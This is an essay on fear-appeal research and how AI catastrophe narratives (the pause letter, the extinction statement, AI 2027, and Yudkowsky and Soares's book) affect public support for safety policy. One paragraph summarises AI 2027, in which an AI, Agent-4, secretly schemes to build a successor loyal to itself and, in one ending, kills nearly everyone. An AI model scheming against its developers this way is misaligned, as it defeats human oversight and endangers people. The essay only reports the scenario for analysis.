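# How fear-inducing AI catastrophe narratives affect public support for safety measures

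## The question and the stories it concerns

AI catastrophe narratives are factual or fictional accounts in which artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, loss of human control or the extinction of humanity. Film-makers and novelists have told such stories for decades. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and campaigners have also told them as serious warnings in open letters, forecasts, books and documentaries such as *The AI Doc*. Many of these people want governments to regulate or halt the development of the most powerful systems.

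The practical question is whether a frightening account of this kind, when it offers no clear remedy, wins support for such policies or makes people avoid the subject. Campaigners who all want stricter rules disagree about this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, opens its public appeal by warning that the race to build superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every mental task) will probably end in human extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that most people will dismiss such a message because people defend themselves against reminders of death, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. But a campaign that leaves out extinction loses the reason MIRI gives for an international halt.

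### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to persuade people to accept a recommended response. The usual example is a cigarette packet with a picture of a diseased lung and a helpline number. An advertisement that showed a rogue AI system shutting down hospitals, followed by a call to support a licensing law, would also be a fear appeal. Many AI catastrophe narratives are not fear appeals, because they contain no recommended response or because the author wants only to entertain or to forecast.

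Perceived threat combines severity, which is how serious a person thinks the harm would be, and susceptibility, which is how likely she thinks it is to affect her. With AI the two can differ widely, since someone may accept that a rogue system could kill everyone but think this extremely unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found a milder version of this pattern among 4,800 Americans. The respondents thought existential harms were less likely than immediate ones such as misinformation and job losses, but expected their impact to be about as great if they occurred.

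Response efficacy is the belief that a proposed remedy would work, for instance that a treaty against superintelligence would stop anyone from building it. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out the remedy themselves. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group, such as a public or a government, can carry it out. Most of this research starts from Kim Witte's 1992 Extended Parallel Process Model (EPPM), in which fear leads people to take protective action when efficacy is high and to defend themselves against the message when it is low.

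One reason to be careful about applying results from health campaigns to AI is that measures such as treaties require people to act together. A smoker who reads the warning on a packet can quit without collective efficacy, the belief that a group can achieve its goals by acting together. A reader who worries about AI may feel able to write to her representative but still doubt that letters influence governments, or that the United States and China would ever agree.

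### Four outcomes

Researchers and campaigners judge the effect of a warning by at least four outcomes. Risk perception is a person's stated judgement of how likely or how bad a harm is. Policy support is stated approval of a public measure, such as creating a regulator or pausing AI development. Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about; pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Action is what people do, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative, giving money or joining a march.

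Suppose a nurse watches a documentary about AI, and her estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity rises from 2 to 10 per cent. She supported a federal AI regulator before the film and still does. When a pollster asks her the next day which problems matter most, she names hospital staffing and rent. She doesn't know of any bill her senator could vote for, and she writes to nobody. Researchers would conclude that the film had worked if they asked her only about the risk, but that it had done nothing if they counted letters to Congress.

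Something similar seems to hold for whole populations. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a share that has held steady. But people in the five-country survey they draw on ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Published results also focus more on risk perception, which takes only a survey question to measure. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across three experiments, including support for AI policies and signing a petition, but the text of their article discusses what people think AI can do, how likely that is and how much it would matter.

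### What four well-known warnings contain

Critics of catastrophe narratives often assume that they offer no way out. Four of the best-known warnings bear this out to very different degrees.

The earliest of these stories appeared on 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), presented the threat through questions about whether humanity should let machines spread propaganda and take over all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace it, and risk losing control of civilisation. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. It also proposed longer-term measures, including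 regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It argued that a pause could work because society has held back other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning.

Ordinary readers could sign this letter but do little else in response. The Future of Life Institute reported 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and its web page later showed 31,810. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the call addresses "a very small pool of actors", meaning those able to train such models.

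The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declare that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no law, treaty or technical measure, and nothing for a reader to do. The organisers instead wanted to make the gravest risks easier to talk about and to publicise how many experts took them seriously. Leaving out any policy probably also helped them collect signatures. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were the sort that the March letter would have stopped.

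The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went slightly further than the one-sentence statement. In it, the director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, institutions and global action, and pointed out that countries had cooperated on the risk of nuclear war. That comparison is a vague argument for collective efficacy. A separate web tool, the Center's *Reach Your Officials About AI*, lets worried citizens have the organisation draft and send a message to their representatives. People who saw only the one-sentence statement, in a headline or on the evening news, would have encountered the threat but none of this other material.

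*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over the work of designing their successors. By September 2027 one of them, Agent-4, is secretly planning to build a successor that will serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. A whistleblower tells the press, and in the imagined uproar 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The story has two endings. In the race ending, which BMann Consulting's *Article* reproduces, an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the slowdown ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of public pressure. Researchers shut Agent-4 off and develop new models whose reasoning humans can read, and the United States and China later accept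 a treaty negotiated by their AI systems.

*AI 2027* contains a remedy, but only as part of its plot. Its authors describe the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and say they disagree with many of the choices in both endings, though they think slowing down is better than racing. By their own account, then, it is not a fear appeal. They invite readers to dispute the forecast and to write rival scenarios for prize money, which suits enthusiasts more than the general public.

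A remedy in a story also has to be believable, and even sympathetic readers can doubt this one. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario but treats the race ending as the only realistic one, and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Readers who agree are left with a vivid threat and little confidence that the remedy would work (low response efficacy).

The same team published its actual advice only in 2026, in the sequel *AI 2040: Plan A*, after millions of people had read the first scenario. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a video about the sequel, describe a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team recommends an agreement among all the major powers.

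Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, state the threat in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the title implies the remedy, that nobody should build superintelligence. On the book's campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the organisers write that every person on Earth will die if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, and they insist that they are not exaggerating. They want an international treaty to ban its development. In this message, severity is as high as it can be, and only the treaty lowers susceptibility.

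This campaign gives ordinary people the most to do. MIRI asks visitors to its website to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others make the same pledge. This condition directly addresses low collective efficacy, because people who think a small march is pointless commit only to a large one. The campaign group PauseAI has used the book in a similar way, organising readings in several countries where people could start to speak up for a treaty. These efforts may not persuade someone who has seen only the book's title in a shop.

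The complaint that such warnings contain no remedy is fair when applied to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, but mostly unfair when applied to the pause letter and the book. Reasons to believe that a proposed remedy would work are scarcer in all three.

Most people probably meet these texts through the news, and reporters may pass on the threat without the remedy. Researchers could measure how often this happens by coding a sample of articles for what they contain, a method called content analysis. Hoes and Gilardi, citing a study of British headlines about ChatGPT by Roe and Perkins (2023), observe that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) cites a study by Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, which found that media attention to the ethics of AI is growing but "shallow". Neither observation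 shows how many articles about a threat also name a remedy, so the belief that AI news emphasizes threats over remedies is only an impression.

In the summer of 2020, Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 scholars about the stories that dominate public talk of AI. The scholars described a split between stories of threat, in which machines take over or people lose their livelihoods, and "myopic solutionism", which treats AI as a simple fix for the world's hardest problems. If they are right, few stories show AI as dangerous and people doing something sensible about it. However, these are the views of a small group of specialists from before ChatGPT, and the researchers stress that they did not study the stories directly.

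### How to read the numbers

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly divide participants into groups, then show one group a warning and the control group something neutral or nothing at all. Because the groups are random, a difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must come from what they saw. Hoes and Gilardi's control group saw no headlines, so a difference between it and the group that read about extinction could come partly from reading about AI in any form. They also had groups that read about immediate harms or about benefits, which helps separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of reading about AI in general.

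Studies use different scales, and a standardised effect size, usually written d, makes their results comparable:

d = (average of the warned group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose that the warned group averages 4.6 on a 7-point scale of concern, the control group averages 4.3, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then d is 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 0.2. By a common rule of thumb from the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58 per cent of the warned group score above the control group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the warning had no effect.

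Other researchers report a regression coefficient, often written b or β, which in a simple experiment is just the gap between the groups in points on the scale. A 7-point scale has six steps from end to end, so a coefficient of 0.3 is a shift of one-twentieth of its length. It is an average, and the same 0.3 would result if three people in ten moved up a full point and the rest stayed put. The length of the scale makes a difference too. In their first study Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, and in their third by 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10. The two figures look alike, but the first is 7 per cent of its scale and the second a little over 3. (Some researchers rescale the answers so that one standard deviation equals 1, and the coefficient then reads like d.)

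The 0.31 is also less reliable. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the headlines had no effect, was 0.04, just under the customary limit of 0.05. Testing many hypotheses will produce a few results under that limit by chance, and Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 across their three studies. After they adjusted for this, the p-value rose to 0.25.

A before-and-after change is the difference between the same people's answers on two occasions, such as before and after they watch a film in a cinema. If average concern rises from 4.0 to 4.6, the change is 0.6, but the film may not have caused all of it. A big news story may have broken between the two surveys, or the viewers may have guessed what the researcher hoped to find. If concern in a similar group that did not see the film rose from 4.0 to 4.4 over the same period, the film's estimated effect is only 0.2. People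 who choose to see a film about the end of the world may also react to it differently from people who would never go.

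## How fear is thought to lead to action or to avoidance

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since at least the early 1950s, and for decades their results seemed to contradict one another. *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (Boster and Mongeau, 1984) described some experiments in which scarier messages were more persuasive, some in which they were less persuasive, and some in which the amount of fear made no difference. A good theory of fear appeals has to explain all three results. Researchers have proposed several theories, most of which keep part of the previous one.

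### From the fear-drive model to the EPPM

The fear-drive model treats fear as an unpleasant state that people act to relieve, much as hunger drives them to eat. A student who sees pictures of diseased gums becomes afraid, starts brushing as the dentist recommends, and feels better. In the simplest version, more fear always means more persuasion. Boster and Mongeau write this as a chain of correlations, where a correlation (r) measures how closely two things rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1:

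r(message, attitude) = r(message, fear) × r(fear, attitude)

Even if scary messages persuade people by making them afraid, the effect could be small, because only some readers will feel afraid and only some of those will be persuaded. If the correlation between how scary a message is and how much fear its readers feel is 0.4, and the correlation between their fear and their agreement with the message is 0.3, then the correlation between scariness and agreement would be only 0.12.

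The student could also relieve her fear by not thinking about her gums. The psychologist Irving Janis allowed for this by proposing that persuasion rises with fear and then falls, in an upside-down U. He and Howard Leventhal argued in 1968 that people who feel little fear dismiss a warning as unimportant, while people who feel intense fear deny the danger or explain it away. They thought moderate fear works best because it makes people alert enough to look for a sensible precaution. But they also thought that the best amount of fear varied with the message, the situation and the person. A researcher could therefore explain almost any result afterwards by deciding that the message had been too frightening or not frightening enough.

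Leventhal's parallel process model, from 1970, separated two things that a frightened person might do. In danger control she looks for ways to deal with the threat, and in fear control she tries to calm herself down. This was a real advance, because it meant that a message could fail without being too frightening. But Leventhal did not specify what decides between the two processes. Boster and Mongeau called the model unfalsifiable for this reason, since it was compatible with every possible result of an experiment. (Leventhal himself expected fear and persuasion to go together for the most part.)

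Ronald Rogers tried to be more precise in his protection motivation theory of 1975. He argued that what matters is what people believe about the threat and the remedy, and that these beliefs multiply:

protection motivation = severity × probability × response efficacy

Protection motivation theory predicts that people won't be motivated to act if they think a threat has no chance of happening, would do no harm, or can't be averted by the proposed response. For example, someone who is certain that no treaty could stop the development of superintelligence would have no motivation to support one, however terrible she thought superintelligence would be. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, later added self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out the response. They tested the combined theory on 153 undergraduate smokers, who read made-up essays that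 varied how likely and how serious smoking-related illness was, how much quitting would help, and how far smokers could control their habit.

In Rogers's theory, a warning without a remedy makes no difference, so the theory can't explain a boomerang effect, in which people who see a warning end up further from the recommended behaviour than people who don't. Kim Witte published the EPPM in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* in 1992 to explain this effect. She took danger control and fear control from Leventhal, and threat and efficacy from Rogers, and proposed that the balance between threat and efficacy determines which process dominates. She also made fear central again, arguing that people who reject a message are trying to get rid of their fear.

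### Two appraisals and three outcomes

Suppose Maria reads that AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone, and that an international treaty could prevent this. In the EPPM, she first appraises the threat, judging how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect her. If she decides that it is trivial or will never happen, she feels no fear and doesn't consider whether the treaty is a good idea. Witte calls this outcome "no response".

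In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), Witte gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 the US government advised 80 million households to test for it. Tests were cheap and simple, and no industry objected to the remedies, but few people responded because most thought their own homes were safe. People who suspected a serious problem in their own home were more inclined to test. Promoting the test more enthusiastically would not have solved the problem, since the public already had a good remedy but saw no reason to use it.

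If Maria finds the threat serious and likely, she becomes afraid, and her fear motivates her to assess the remedy. She asks whether a treaty would work (response efficacy) and whether she could do anything to bring one about (self-efficacy). If she is confident enough, she moves into danger control and might tell a pollster that she supports the treaty, or write to her senator. If she isn't, she moves into fear control. In either case, the more threatened she feels, the stronger her reaction.

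Fear control can take several forms. Maria might avoid the subject by closing the article and scrolling past the next one. She might deny the danger by telling herself that someone can always pull the plug. She might derogate the message by calling it exaggerated, or show reactance, which is anger at what feels like an attempt to manipulate her. But none of these responses proves that she is defending herself against fear, since some people call extinction warnings exaggerated because they have looked at the arguments and found them weak.

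Witte's critical point is the moment when perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. People with very high efficacy never reach it, so each increase in threat makes them keener to act. People with very low efficacy reach it immediately. Those in between accept the message more and more as the threat grows, until the threat suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up. Janis proposed this upside-down U for everyone, but in the EPPM it applies only to people with moderate efficacy.

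Many AI catastrophe narratives name no remedy. Witte claims that when a message offers none, people fall back on past experience and existing beliefs, and become more likely to engage in fear control. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide for health communicators, includes only the second claim, warning that fear appeals which don't explain how to reduce a risk can backfire. But the first claim matters a great deal for AI. Someone who reads the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and thinks governments handled nuclear weapons reasonably well may think of a treaty and believe it would work, while a reader who expects nothing from governments might see only the threat.

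### What would count against the model

The central claim of the EPPM is that threat and efficacy interact, which means that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. For support for an AI policy, a researcher can write this as:

support = a + b·threat + c·efficacy + d·(threat × efficacy)

The numbers a, b, c and d are what the researcher estimates from the data. For a person with a given level of efficacy, one extra point of perceived threat changes support by

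b + d·efficacy

This quantity is the slope of threat. Suppose people rate efficacy from 0 to 6, b is −0.3 and d is 0.1. An extra point of threat then lowers support by 0.3 among people who rate efficacy at 0, has no effect among those who rate it at 3, and raises support by 0.3 among those who rate it at 6. The strong claim behind the worry about catastrophe narratives is that the slope is zero or negative when efficacy is low.

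The main alternative is that the effects of threat and efficacy add together. Then d is zero and b is positive, so a scarier warning wins the same amount of extra support whether or not people believe the danger can be averted. On this view, a campaigner with no remedy to offer should still issue the warning. There is some reason to take this seriously, since *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which Witte herself wrote with Mike Allen, concluded that strong fear appeals persuade more than weak ones.

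The theories make different predictions about people who have no confidence in any remedy. If a warning lowers their support, that favours Witte over Rogers, because Rogers treats a warning's effect as the product of three quantities that are never negative, so it can fall to zero but not below. No effect would be consistent with both theories, and a rise in support would count against both.

A positive interaction between threat and efficacy does not by itself show that warnings backfire. If b, the effect of threat at zero efficacy, is 0.1 and d, the interaction, is 0.05, an extra point of threat raises support by 0.1 among people with no efficacy and by 0.4 among people with the most. The warning is four times as effective with a remedy, but it still helps without one. People who discuss fear appeals often treat "warnings work better with a remedy" as if it meant "warnings without a remedy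 do harm". The second claim requires the total effect of threat to be negative when efficacy is low, not just a positive d, so an experiment can easily confirm the first claim and refute the second.

The equation also simplifies the EPPM, because it assumes a straight line for each level of efficacy. Detecting the rise and fall that Witte expects among people with moderate efficacy would require at least three strengths of warning, and preferably more. If support never falls, a defender of the model can reply that nobody was frightened enough to reach the critical point, which Witte thinks probably varies with the topic, the population and the individual. Unless researchers say beforehand roughly where they expect that point, the EPPM is hard to refute and so has the same fault as Leventhal's model.

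Researchers also need to vary threat and efficacy independently and assign people to the versions at random. If they only measure beliefs about both in a survey, people who believe in a remedy may differ from people who don't in education, politics or temperament, and any of these could explain the result. *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot*, a test of the EPPM on college students, reports that as few as six studies in nearly 70 years have run such experiments and also recorded what people did afterwards.

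### Scoring individual readers

Witte also wanted a way to find out which process dominates in an audience before a campaign begins. Her advice differs for the two groups. People in danger control should hear about both the threat and the remedy, so that they stay motivated. People in fear control should hear only about the remedy, because they are already too frightened. To tell them apart she proposed the discriminating value:

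discriminating value = standardised efficacy − standardised threat

To standardise a score, a researcher subtracts the average for the whole sample and divides by the standard deviation. A positive value predicts danger control and a negative value predicts fear control.

Suppose a large group of people read a warning about AI that recommends a treaty. On scales from 1 to 7, the group's perceived threat averages 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and its perceived efficacy averages 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0. These numbers are invented.

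| Invented reader | Threat | Efficacy | Standardised threat | Standardised efficacy | Discriminating value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5.5 | 5.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Ben | 7.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Carol | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

Ana finds the threat serious and has unusually strong faith in the treaty, so the formula puts her in danger control. Ben is terrified and sees no way out, so it puts him in fear control. The EPPM predicts both results. But Carol, who thinks the warning is nonsense and has little faith in the treaty, gets the same score as Ana. The EPPM predicts that Carol won't respond at all because she never got past the threat appraisal, a first step that the formula leaves out.

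The zero point is also a problem because standardised scores are distances from the sample's average, so in most samples roughly half the people will get a negative value whatever they think. The formula can rank readers within a group, but it can't show that a whole audience has crossed the critical point. Witte's own worked example uses raw totals instead, which can change the answer. Ana's raw efficacy minus her raw threat is −0.5, which would put her in fear control.

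*Response to self-care practice messages among patients with diabetes mellitus*, a survey of 343 people in Ethiopia, shows how much the choice of method matters in practice. The discriminating value put 50.4 per cent of the patients in fear control. Sorting them into four groups by high or low threat and high or low efficacy put only 17.8 per cent there. A clinic that followed Witte's advice would avoid mentioning the dangers of diabetes to about half of its patients under the first method and to fewer than a fifth under the second.

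Witte tested the formula in two small pilot studies, in which students read a message about AIDS and condoms. In the first, with 40 students, those with positive values had better attitudes to condoms (5.06 against 4.24) and were less inclined to avoid the subject (1.77 against 2.36), and both differences were statistically significant. In the second, with 146 students, only the difference in attitudes was significant. Condom use six weeks later differed in the predicted direction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Students with positive values were also slightly more likely to call the message exaggerated or boring, the opposite of what Witte had predicted. The difference in attitudes in the second study may be partly due to overlapping questions, because she measured efficacy partly by asking whether condoms prevent AIDS, and attitudes partly by asking whether condoms are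 effective. She described the statistical support as weak and the results as preliminary.

She also pointed out that it's hard to ask people whether they are avoiding a threat, because those who are won't know it, so she checked her questions against a memory test and a task in which people listed their thoughts. Researchers studying AI warnings could record how long people spend on an article, or whether they choose to read another on the subject. They should also be careful with questions about the threat itself, because someone who has calmed herself by deciding that AI is harmless will report a low perceived threat, just like someone the warning never frightened.

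### From personal health to AI policy

No one can regulate AI alone, so an ordinary citizen has almost no self-efficacy for preventing an AI catastrophe. Read literally, the EPPM implies that she will go straight into fear control whenever she believes a serious warning.

Witte extended the model to public dangers using a map of risks by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who had found that laypeople judge a hazard partly by how much they dread it and partly by how new and poorly understood it seems. Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology are among the hazards that score high on both. Witte suggested that these hazards are the ones that combine high threat with low efficacy. Superintelligence would probably belong with them, since it is new, hard to observe and, according to those who warn of it, catastrophic and uncontrollable.

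However, people may get a sense of control from measures that others take. Witte cites a poll carried out near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when governments were telling people that their own reactors were safe. Only 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40 per cent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public in an accident, and 43 per cent wanted information about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation. Residents could not run a reactor or organise an evacuation themselves, so the poll suggests that frightened people take an interest in collective remedies, although it doesn't show that hearing about them makes anyone less defensive.

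*Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza* (Barnett, Balicer and colleagues, 2009) applied the model to 1,835 employees of American health departments. The odds of being willing to work through a flu pandemic were about 32 times as high among employees who perceived both high threat and high efficacy as among those who perceived little of either. Working through a pandemic is a group response to a shared danger, so it is closer to AI policy than smoking is. But each employee had a particular job to do, training for it, and a supervisor who would notice an absence, and people who worry about AI seldom have anything like this.

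The COVID-19 pandemic was another shared danger, though again one with remedies that people could carry out themselves. Zhao and Wu (2021), in *From Information Exposure to Protective Behaviors*, surveyed 1,946 people in China in February 2020. Those who believed more strongly in measures such as masks and handwashing, and in their own ability to follow them, took more precautions. A difference of one standard deviation in these efficacy beliefs went with a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation in behaviour (coefficient 0.76). Perceived threat and fear had slightly negative coefficients (−0.06 and −0.05), which Zhao and Wu considered contrary to the EPPM. The efficacy coefficient is probably inflated, because the answers about efficacy and behaviour overlapped so much that the two were barely separate measures.

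Zhao and Wu also found that people who heard more about the virus from the news reported higher threat and higher efficacy, while people who heard more from family and friends reported higher threat but lower efficacy. If this is also true of AI, a documentary that ends with a proposal for a treaty might reach many people through a worried friend who mentions only the risk of extinction. But Zhao and Wu surveyed people only once, and anxious people with little faith in the precautions may have talked to family and friends more.

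How much a citizen's sense of efficacy matters also depends on which outcome a researcher measures. Telling a pollster that you support an AI regulator takes little effort, so people can do it even if they feel unable to help create one. Writing to a senator or joining a march requires some belief that it will make a difference. Low efficacy should therefore reduce action more than policy support, and a study that finds no backlash in people's stated opinions can't rule out that the same warning made them less likely to act.

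Trust in government plays the role here that confidence in a medicine plays in the health studies. Suppose two readers are equally afraid of AI, but one thinks federal agencies generally do their job and the other thinks they serve the companies they oversee. The first reader would see a proposed AI regulator as a remedy, while the second would expect it to fail and might suspect the author of using fear to expand the government. An experiment that averaged their responses could find no effect even if the warning had moved them in opposite directions. To detect this, researchers would need to measure trust before people see the warning.

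### Questions that supply a remedy

Another difficulty with surveys about AI is that respondents can learn of a remedy from the questions themselves. A pollster who asks "Would you support a federal agency that tests powerful AI systems before their release?" tells the respondent that such an agency is possible. If she was frightened and had no idea what anyone could do, she can now support a remedy just by saying yes, a choice she may never be offered outside the survey.

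Polls could therefore find strong support for regulation among people who normally avoid thinking about AI. The same problem affects experiments that show people a warning without a remedy and then ask about a list of policies. The list itself describes remedies, so the experiment no longer tests a warning without one. People who avoid the subject most strongly may also abandon a survey about AI, which would leave their opinions out of the results.

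This is a reason to doubt that polls can rule out avoidance, but it isn't evidence that avoidance is common. Naming an agency doesn't persuade people that it would work, and a cynic may be as hopeless after reading the question as before. Researchers could find out how much the wording matters by first asking half of their participants to write what, if anything, should be done about AI. If a warning makes people more likely to approve policies from a list but no more likely to suggest one, the list probably accounts for some of the added approval.

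### Fear of death

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail for a different reason. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves psychologically from the terror they would otherwise feel at knowing they will die. Demirtaş-Madran (2021), in *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*, explains that the theory distinguishes two kinds of defence. When people are consciously thinking about death, they use proximal defences, such as denying that they are at risk or resolving to live more healthily. Once the thought has faded to the edge of awareness, they use distal defences, holding on more tightly to their self-esteem and their culture's values.

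Trippenbach and colleagues expect a sentence like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to trigger these defences, and they suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it". This view is more pessimistic than the EPPM. If they are right, people will avoid an extinction warning even when it comes with a good remedy, because the mention of death itself makes them avoid it.

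The evidence for the theory is weaker than it once looked. In a typical experiment, some people write about their own death and others about something else, such as watching television. Americans who wrote about death then seemed to view an essay praising the United States more favourably and one criticising it less favourably. Many Labs 4, published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2022, repeated one of these experiments in 17 laboratories with about 1,500 participants. It did not reproduce the effect, even in the laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad did not find the effect either in two preregistered experiments published the same year. Supporters of the theory dispute how the Many Labs team handled its data.

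These failures concern distal defences. They don't refute the idea that people avoid reading about their own deaths, which is closer to what Trippenbach and colleagues' argument needs. But the theory doesn't clearly predict that people will dismiss such messages. As Demirtaş-Madran notes, people who are thinking about death sometimes protect themselves by following the advice they are given, and during the pandemic the same fear could lead one person to wear a mask and another to call the virus a conspiracy. Distal defences would make people cling to opinions they already hold, so an extinction warning might increase support for AI regulation among people who like regulation and reduce it among people who don't.

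Trippenbach and colleagues also have to make exceptions to the idea that reminders of death make people look away. They accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, mobilised people, and attribute this to many viewers remembering the Second World War and everyone having seen pictures of Hiroshima. Familiarity with the danger is a plausible explanation, but if reminders of death make people look away, a film that showed many Americans dying should have failed however familiar the danger was. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people in AI safety, who were moved to act by warnings of extinction, are unusually able to face death. That could be true, but they offer it as a question for further research and cite no study of it.

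### Distance and framing

People may also ignore AI catastrophe because it seems remote, without ever becoming frightened enough to become defensive. Psychologists call this remoteness psychological distance, and usually divide it into distance in time, in space, between oneself and other people, and between what is real and what is possible. According to construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, people think about distant things more abstractly. A parent can much more easily imagine her teenage son becoming attached to a chatbot this year than an unknown AI system killing everyone by some unknown method in 2035.

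Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that an AI takeover has no precedent in anyone's life. They add that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which AI systems improve faster and faster, feels unrealistic to them. To support the importance of personal experience, they cite the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. This effect concerns memory, so it does not show that people who remember a story about a chatbot and a child will demand a new law.

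The distance explanation overlaps with the EPPM, because someone who thinks a threat is remote will usually also think it unlikely and fail to respond, but it leads to different advice. A more vivid account of how AI could kill Maria's family will make things worse if she is in fear control, but it might prompt her to act if AI catastrophe merely seems remote to her. Avoidance and indifference look much alike from outside, since in both cases she reads nothing and does nothing, so researchers must measure fear as well as inaction to tell them apart.

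Framing theory concerns what a message emphasises rather than how frightening it is. In an influential 1993 definition, the political scientist Robert Entman wrote that framing means selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. "AI could escape our control" and "a few companies are gambling with your life" can describe the same danger. The first makes it sound like a technical fault that engineers might fix, while the second blames someone, which makes a law seem more appropriate. The two messages could lead to different levels of policy support even if they frightened people equally.

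Framing theory rarely predicts which frame will work best. When Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children outperformed messages about existential risk, the result fitted framing theory, terror management theory and psychological distance equally well. The messages about jobs and extinction differed in whether anyone dies, how familiar the harm is and who is to blame, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

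A better test would keep the cause and the culprit the same and vary only whether the harm kills people and whether the message contains a credible remedy. If terror management theory is right, the deadly version should win little support with or without the remedy. If the EPPM is right, adding a credible remedy should make the deadly version persuasive. Researchers could test psychological distance separately by moving the same catastrophe from 2060 to 2030. The earlier date should increase support among people who had ignored the threat because it was remote, and reduce support among those who were already frightened and saw no way out.

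## What trials of health warnings found

Researchers have tested frightening messages on health subjects from tooth decay to HIV. They still disagree about warnings that give people little hope of avoiding the danger. Some think these warnings make people less willing to act than if they had seen no warning at all, while others think they are only less effective than warnings that offer a convincing remedy.

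### Teeth and tetanus

For *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) prepared three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene for high-school students in Connecticut. They divided 200 students into four groups. Three groups each heard a different version, and the fourth heard nothing about teeth. Every version contained the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice. The strong version emphasized pain, disease and damage to the body, the moderate version described these dangers more factually, and the minimal version rarely mentioned them.

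A week later the students reported how they were looking after their teeth. The share who had moved towards the advice exceeded the share who had moved away from it by 36 percentage points in the minimal group, 22 in the moderate group and only 8 in the strong group. The two shares were equal in the control group, which heard a lecture about the human eye instead. Students rated the strong lecture as more interesting, but they also disliked it more and complained more about its content. Janis and Feshbach suspected that the strong lecture had left students too tense for the advice to reassure them, and that people in this state want to ignore a threat or play it down. Janis and Terwilliger (1962) drew a similar conclusion from an experiment in which 31 adult smokers read a strong or a mild warning about smoking.

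The strong lecture did less good than the milder ones, but it did not make students neglect their teeth. Its effect was too small to distinguish from no effect. All three lectures gave the same advice, so the experiment can't show what happens when a warning lacks a remedy.

Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, varied both the fear and the advice. They gave Yale seniors one of two booklets about tetanus, one more frightening than the other, and urged them to get a free injection. Some students also received a specific plan, with a map showing the campus health centre, a list of injection times, and a request to find a free slot in their week. The more frightening booklet gave students a better opinion of the injection and a stronger intention to have it, but had no effect on how many got it. About 28 per cent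 of students with a plan got the injection, compared with 3 per cent of those without one.

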